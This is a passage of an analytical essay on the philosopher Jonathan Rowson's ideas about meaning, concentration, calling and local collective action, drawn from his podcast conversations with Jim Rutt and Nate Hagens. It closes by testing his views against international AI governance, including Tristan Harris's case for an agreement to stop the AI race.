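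Rowson used Rutt himself as an example. Rutt had said that people talk about a meaning crisis but that he didn't have one. He thought humans may be the only intelligent species in the universe, and that if so, their task is to avoid destroying themselves and then to "bring the universe to life", which might take a few million years for this galaxy alone. Rowson told him that this was a cosmological vision too. Rowson was right, because Rutt started from the view that life is more interesting than lifeless matter, which is a value judgement that observation can't confirm.

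But Rutt is also a good counterexample to the strong version of the flip. He is more or less a physicalist, and he has found a purpose that gives him reason to care about the climate and the state of public debate. That purpose suits a species better than a person, though, and would give little help to a nurse choosing between two jobs.

Rowson had doubts about the meaning crisis. He told Rutt it had never been obvious to him that people have too little meaning. "If anything, it's too much," he said. He added that this varies from person to person, and that others define the crisis quite precisely, such as John Vervaeke, who has given some 50 hours of lectures on it.

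Rowson didn't elaborate, but the philosopher and psychotherapist Mark Vernon, who has worked with him on Perspectiva's ideas about education, makes a similar argument at more length. In an interview, Rovere and Vernon (2025) discuss Vernon's view that an excess of meanings has flattened experience into a "horizontal flatland", which people can escape only by recovering a sense of soul and spirit. On this view, someone who comes across a dozen urgent causes in an evening online needs a way to tell which one deserves their life. Being unable to tell may still feel like having no meaning at all, so Rowson and the people who speak of a meaning crisis could be describing the same experience.

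### The formation and the fun

Rowson uses "formation" to translate the German word Bildung. In his 2023 slides for *Perspectiva in 10 premises*, he defines it as "transformative civic, aesthetic and moral education". He told Hagens that it needs to reach only a critical mass of people, who would come to think an economy exists to support learning rather than to make people richer.

He was partly responding to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who thinks that climate change exceeds humanity's "present cognitive and emotional abilities" and that people will therefore have to watch themselves fail. Rowson focused on the word "present" and wanted to know what those abilities are and how people could increase them. Robert Kegan, whose course on adult development he took at Harvard, had convinced him that adults can keep growing, though he told Rutt that nobody should place all their hope in this.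 He said "we don't know yet" how institutions could bring about such learning.

Rowson chose "fun" partly for the alliteration and partly to refer to a joke that the way to solve the planet's problems is to throw a better party. Shoppers are in a "consumerist trance" and politicians win elections by promising growth, so he wants small communities to show them something more appealing. When he summed up the programme a moment later, he replaced "fun" with "a new political economy", which is a much larger aim. A festival is easier to enjoy than an economy because it lasts only a few days and people can return to their paid work afterwards. Still, this part of the programme would be the easiest to test, because people could set up such communities and see who joins, who stays and how much they consume.

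### Concentration as freedom

Rowson's idea of what could replace the pleasures of consumption comes from chess. As a boy he won £200 worth of chess books in a prize draw and spent almost every day after school reading them at the board until dinner. He told Rutt that what most people get from chess is the experience of concentrating, sometimes for hours. He said a person who can do that without interruption is either too busy to be unhappy or simply happy.

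Rowson thinks concentration is essential to positive freedom, which is the capacity to live a worthwhile life and depends on habits that people have to acquire. Political philosophers distinguish this from negative freedom, the absence of interference, which a person can have plenty of and still waste. Rowson also thinks any society beyond consumerism will have to value concentration more highly. Consumerism sustains people with "simple addictive pleasures", which they are unlikely to give up unless they find something else rewarding. Concentration can be rewarding, and it uses few materials.

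Some economists who study how to live without economic growth want to design society around flow, the absorption people feel in a task that stretches their skill. One of them is Tim Jackson, at whose research centre Rowson has worked. Rowson values flow but told Rutt that it is "basically value neutral". He said people can get it from a slot machine, and something like it from social media, without becoming better at anything. He defines concentration as the ability to direct one's attention to things that are good and true, and he thinks flow follows from it. He doesn't think effort alone produces concentration. He used to tell his chess pupils to tune an air guitar before a game, because their nerves, like the strings, should be neither too tight nor too loose.

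The slot machine is a doubtful example, since a gambler has hardly any skill for it to stretch. Concentration also seems as morally neutral as flow, because a forger needs a great deal of it. Rowson avoids this problem only by including good aims in his definition. Still, someone who has learned to concentrate can decide to stop, while a gambler often can't, and the freedom lies more in that control than in the absorption.

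Rowson wants schools and policymakers to cultivate concentration, a position open to an objection that Rutt took from Isaiah Berlin's essay "Two Concepts of Liberty". Berlin warned that positive freedom can lead to totalitarianism. Once people divide a person into a better self and a worse one, officials can claim to know what the better self wants, force the person to do it, and call the result freedom. Rutt shared Rowson's dislike of using freedom for pornography and marijuana, but asked how anyone could keep positive freedom from turning into something like Nazism or Marxism-Leninism.

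Rowson called Berlin's essay "a terrible piece of analytical philosophy". He thought Berlin assumes that anyone with a definite idea of the good life will end up forcing it on everyone. He granted that there is a risk, that planners are always close to telling people how to live, and that the warning was partly prophetic. But he thought that overstating the risk also did harm, and mentioned surveillance capitalism and climate collapse. In the transcript he blames these on too much "positive liberty", though the argument makes sense only if he meant "negative".

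Rowson is right that a society can favour a way of life without imposing it. A town that builds a public library encourages people to read but doesn't force anyone to use it. But his hope that people will "want what we want to want" relies on the same division of the self that worried Berlin. That division is harmless as long as people decide for themselves which of their desires to endorse. Education makes this harder to guarantee, because it shapes children's desires before they can judge them. When Hagens asked what he would do with a magic wand, Rowson wished that everyone had a regular meditation or yoga practice, for half an hour to an hour a day. A government that tried to bring this about would have to decide what to do about people who didn't want to take part.

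### Calling

Rowson was reluctant to give Hagens's audience advice, because advice that suits everyone, such as sleeping well and taking walks, is usually not what anyone needs to hear. Instead he spoke in favor of the idea of a calling. He is "maybe 80%" confident that each person has a sense, perhaps a quiet one, of what they are meant to be doing. This sense can feel mystical, but he said it may just reflect a person's skills, history and circumstances. He also wants callings to respond to the needs of the time, which is part of what he means by collective individuation.

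Rowson's own life is an example. His published chess rating peaked at 2599, and he told Rutt that some days he still regrets not pushing harder. Yet he had felt "closer to who I was meant to be" when thinking about what chess meant than when trying to win a tournament. A parent with debts, for example, might have a similar feeling about other work but be unable to afford to act on it.

Hagens also said that young people sometimes tell him they don't have a passion or a purpose. Rowson said he didn't know how to advise them. People usually find themselves by stepping back from their society and then rejoining it on their own terms, but many of the young can't imagine owning a home or wanting what the world has to offer. Borrowing a line from the writer Bonnitta Roy, he said they have to "individuate themselves from the whole world". He would rather listen to them and ask when they lose track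 of time, alone or with friends, and what a world built on those feelings would look like. This makes flow a guide to one's calling, although he had told Rutt that flow is no indication of value. His approach would work better if he also asked whether the thing that absorbs them is worth doing.

### Living with tragedy

Hagens also asked how people who think about disaster all day can avoid swinging in and out of despair. They discussed a distinction between pre-tragic, tragic and post-tragic attitudes to life, which Rowson credits to the philosopher of education Zak Stein and the spiritual writer Marc Gafni. A baby giggling in its mother's arms has the pre-tragic attitude, which Rowson fully approves of. People enter the tragic attitude when someone they love dies, and they are meant to feel that loss. In the post-tragic attitude, they love life again as they did early on, but now with the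 knowledge of loss. Rowson thinks grief itself makes this possible, because people grieve only over things that matter, so even in tragedy they can see that life has meaning.

Rowson said that nobody should treat the post-tragic as an achievement, but he does rank it by calling it "closer to the whole truth" and putting it first in his written list of the qualities of an emerging sensibility. He hesitated to describe himself as post-tragic, because he knows people whose lives have utterly fallen apart and his own has not.

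His practical suggestion was "agility with your attention". He said there is a time to look clearly at how hard it will be to change the economy before ecosystems collapse, and a time to go to the park with your child or your dog. He values the same control of attention in chess, and it requires no particular view of consciousness. The hard part is returning to the problem afterwards, since someone who has learned to look away from bad news can easily go on doing it.

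## What he said about politics and collective action

Rowson thinks people approach the state of the world the way they approach problems in their own lives, such as a leak in the kitchen that has to be fixed. They see a huge problem and look for a solution of the same size. He told Hagens on The Great Simplification that this is "a kind of category error", because nobody is in a position to fix the planet that way.

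### Context and arena

Rowson values figures on the world's energy use, economy and debt, and he praised Hagens for explaining them. But he said these figures describe the context for people's actions, and that people can only ever act on a smaller scale. "There is no world government, there is no way in at that level," he said. By "local" he means whatever is close to a person, which can be an online community as well as a street or a garden. He thinks the challenge is "to coordinate the local action at scale".

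Rowson had made a related point on The Jim Rutt Show in 2021, when he said the global "we" that campaigners appeal to is "something to aspire to, to be fought for". Rutt estimated that existing technology could solve the climate problem, with no magic necessary, through an effort on the scale of the Second World War spread over about 80 years. Rowson called politics "a kind of magic" and replied that it was the difficulty.

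The distinction between context and arena is a relief to people who feel guilty about failing to save the world, but it leaves open who would do the coordinating. Rutt has one answer from Game B, a movement he helped start. Communities of about 150 people, and larger ones of a couple of thousand, would choose their own way of life within limits such as a cap on energy use per person. Rowson wanted any such scheme to leave room for variety, and Rutt agreed. But a cap works only if someone can enforce it, and that would fall to the kind of global authority that Rowson says doesn't exist.

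### Collective individuation

Hagens credited Rowson with coining "collective individuation", his phrase for finding one's own part in a shared predicament. Rowson wasn't sure he had coined it, and the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon was already writing about collective individuation in the 1950s.

Rowson's version has two sources. The first is the psychologist Carl Jung. As Rowson explains it, individuation for Jung means freeing yourself from society's influence, finding your own voice and becoming who you are meant to be. Rowson thinks this can shrink to "you do you, I'll do me", so he ties it to the historical and ecological situation, and the question becomes "what am I called upon to be?" For example, an accountant worried about the climate might do more good by checking companies' emissions figures than by joining a protest camp. Saban (2025), in *Dissolving the Psychological Subject*,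 argues that Jung's psychology can already reach beyond the individual, though this capacity is mostly implicit, so Rowson may be developing Jung more than correcting him.

The second source is the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it. Ostrom showed that real communities often avoid this. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade people to send more cows to the common alpine meadow than they could feed over the winter. Rowson told Hagens that people often deal with apparently insurmountable problems through "trust and trade-offs and rituals", and he called collective individuation "an antidote to despair".

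Rowson draws more on Ostrom's optimism than on her account of how commons last. The lasting commons she studied typically had clear membership, members who monitored one another, and penalties that started small. Personal callings provide none of these, and people who have each found their work may still work toward different ends. Ostrom supports him better on the scale of action. In a 2009 paper for the World Bank, she argued that cities, regions and countries should act on climate change without waiting for a global treaty.

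### Seeing the enemy as human

Rowson developed a habit of looking for the other side's case through years of playing chess. He said that when a friend or his wife complains about someone, he has to work hard not to reply that the other person has a point. He sometimes imagines being the chief executive of Shell and trying to persuade the board of something.

He told Hagens about a workshop on climate change that he had raised money for at the Royal Society of Arts. It drew on constellations therapy, in which members of a group stand in for the parts of someone's problem. A woman who worked on climate change said it pained her to attack the fossil fuel industry when her own life depended on its products. She chose people to represent herself, the industry and the other parties. They reported how their bodies felt and moved accordingly, but weren't supposed to act out a role. Someone who felt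 uncomfortable being looked at by the industry's representative could ask that person to turn round.

The facilitator had the industry's representative say "I am evil", which he said felt like "bollocks". Then he tried "I am the past", which felt "about right". The woman found this cathartic. Rowson concluded that the task was to help the industry become the past, though he added that "maybe they are evil too".

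The exercise gave the woman a way to think about work that had begun to trouble her, but it isn't evidence about oil companies, because the man was only standing in for one and few people would feel comfortable calling themselves evil. Sympathy for the people in an industry can also obscure what their employers have done. From the late 1970s, Exxon's scientists accurately predicted global warming while the company publicly cast doubt on the science. Rowson guards against excusing such companies by denying any "moral equivalence" between them and the people who use their products. But he thinks nearly everyone, including himself, is complicit to some degree. He told Hagens that people may one day see the animal industry as "a kind of abomination", and admitted that he still enjoys the occasional meat dish.

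### The antidebate

Perspectiva has tried to turn this attitude into a public event. According to Perspectiva's *Antidebate*, debates reward quick thinking, confidence and attacks on the weakest part of the other side's case. Dialogue is gentler but lacks the tension that makes people watch a contest. Perspectiva therefore wants an antidebate to be both competitive and collaborative. Participants strive for "verition", a felt experience of being in the truth, and their contributions are assessed for emotional, aesthetic and spiritual qualities as well as intellectual ones.

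Rowson told Hagens about a recent discussion of climate change in which the participants argued over which question to discuss and then voted. They chose the claim that humanity is too weak to solve the climate crisis, partly because some of them hated it and wanted to challenge it, while others thought it finally got to the real problem. They then asked who exactly was too weak. Rowson contrasted this with "a get the bastards conversation" about fossil fuel companies, which never seems entirely true to him.

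The question suited his argument. It assumes that humanity is a single agent with a certain amount of strength, which is the "we" that he says doesn't exist yet. Asking who is weak shifts attention to separate actors, whose strength varies. A national government may be too weak to stand up to the oil companies while a town council is able to insulate its housing.

Rowson didn't tell Hagens whether anyone changed their mind. Participants may not have needed to reach a conclusion, since the topics listed for The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 229 Jonathan Rowson on the Antidebate* (2024) include "why answering the question isn't necessary". That makes it hard to say when an antidebate has failed. One test would be to hold an ordinary debate on the same question and compare how well each audience explains the view it disagrees with. The John Templeton Foundation describes the antidebate as "a nascent methodology",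 so it is early to expect such results.

### The next move

Hagens asked how people can escape a loop in which the facts get worse and the critics get louder. Rowson said he tries not to let critique go on for long without "vision and method". A vision is an idea of where to go, which people will always contest, and a method is a way of getting there. By this standard, someone who opposes a new gas power station should also say where the town will get its electricity and who could start building the alternative.

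Hagens later asked for a chess move that might soften humanity's landing. Rowson said it is a bit of a myth that chess players think very far ahead. He said some positions allow long calculations, but quoted Svidler's remark that anything longer than four moves has a mistake in it. In his view, the player's job is to see the position as clearly as possible and find the next move.

This is sensible advice against grand plans, but grandmasters learn to judge the next move from thousands of games with clear results, and nobody has comparable experience with civilisations. Rowson had also conceded on The Jim Rutt Show that life has more than two players and that its rules sometimes change.

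He and Rutt differed over how long to think before acting. Rowson likes a line by the writer Bayo Akomolafe that the times are urgent, so people have to slow down, because it takes time to work out what wise action would be. Rutt said it depends on how fast the surroundings are changing. A steelmaker in 1930 had time to deliberate, but an internet company that spent a year studying its options around 1999 would have fallen behind its rivals.

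### People and institutions

In the same conversation, Rutt said that people can be as educated as they like, but without the right institutions "that ain't going to do anything". Rowson answered that the two are "completely co-arising". They barely disagreed, because Rutt had already said that individuals and institutions need to evolve together. Rutt explained that a quarrel between supporters of personal change and supporters of institutions had destroyed the first version of Game B. Rowson is weary of what the sociologist Daniel Görtz calls the "yoga bourgeoisie", who talk about love but never about macroeconomics or Vladimir Putin.

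Neither of them said whether a charity that can afford only one project should run courses or campaign for a law. The history of smoking gives some support to each choice. Bans in offices and pubs changed what even smokers thought was normal, but governments passed them only after decades of health education.

If institutions shape people, those who design institutions partly decide what kind of people there will be. This brings Rowson close to the "crypto fascist" danger he saw in the political metamodernists' plans for mass education, and it raises Berlin's worry about positive freedom. Rowson's preference for small experiments is a partial safeguard, because people can leave an experiment more easily than a national programme.

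Starting small is difficult too, as Hagens found when he tried to have these conversations near his home. When Rowson hosted an event with Schmachtenberger in London, some of the neighbours who came marvelled at Schmachtenberger's "galaxy brain", but others couldn't follow what he was saying. In March 2026, on The Great Simplification, Hagens said that a listener in Singapore had started a group without his involvement, and that 30 or 40 people meet every week to watch an episode and discuss it. This fits Rowson's broad sense of "local", although running a discussion group is much easier than coordinating action.

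### AI as a test case

Rowson didn't apply this argument to AI, although he had asked who owns the technology. AI is a hard case for his argument because a few companies and governments control much of its development. If they could agree among themselves on what to do, people would have a way to act at the global level after all.

Hagens's guest in the March 2026 episode was Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. Harris said that AI companies keep racing because each believes that "if I don't do it, someone else will". He traced this belief through the companies' history, in which founders who hoped to make AI safer added new competitors. Elon Musk helped to start OpenAI because he didn't trust Google with the technology, and Dario Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic because he didn't think OpenAI was being safe enough.

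Harris wants an international agreement to prevent AI that humans can't control, since national laws can't end a race between nations. He also supports boycotts, state laws and resignations from companies that enable mass surveillance. He argued that a boycott could influence OpenAI because the company has to show investors a growing number of subscribers, but he admitted that boycotts aren't enough. He said that no single person, company or ordinary country can stop the race, which is close to Rowson's view. But Rowson tells people to find a smaller arena, while Harris wants them to work for an international agreement.

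Harris pointed out that rivals have cooperated before when their survival was at stake. India and Pakistan shared the waters of the Indus for more than 60 years under a treaty that outlasted several wars, and in 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. But such cooperation can be fragile. India suspended the treaty in 2025, and the agreement between Biden and Xi included no way to check whether either side was keeping to it.

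He also thinks a film can help create the missing "we". He hoped that *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which he appears, would have a similar effect to *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war. In his account, people in both superpowers eventually saw the drama and knew that the other side feared the same thing, which helped make arms control possible. But Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev held their Reykjavik summit in 1986, before Soviet television showed the film. Reagan had seen it in 1983, and it depressed him. If the film helped, it probably did so by moving Reagan, one of the few people who could act.

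One of the first political steps on AI also depended on a few powerful people. In July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, voluntarily promised the White House that outside experts would help test their systems before release. Outside testers can do some of the monitoring that members of Ostrom's commons did themselves. But the seven included no Chinese company, and the commitments set no penalty for breaking them.

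Britain brought in other governments in November 2023 with a summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which calls for cooperation on the risks of the most advanced AI but isn't binding either. The European Union went further in 2024 by passing a binding law, the AI Act. It requires developers who offer the most powerful models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, even if they are based abroad.

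Rowson is right that nobody can act for the whole world on AI, since even the American government would need China's agreement to end the race. But there are institutions between the global and the local, such as the European Union, the US Congress and the boards of a few companies, whose decisions affect people far beyond their own members. He could call a boardroom local to the people who sit in it, but acting locally would then mean something very different for a director of OpenAI than for a hairdresser. A hairdresser can vote, write to a representative or cancel a subscription, but needs many others to do the same. Persuading that many people through slow conversation could take years, and by Rutt's rule about pace, AI is changing too fast for anyone to rely on that alone.
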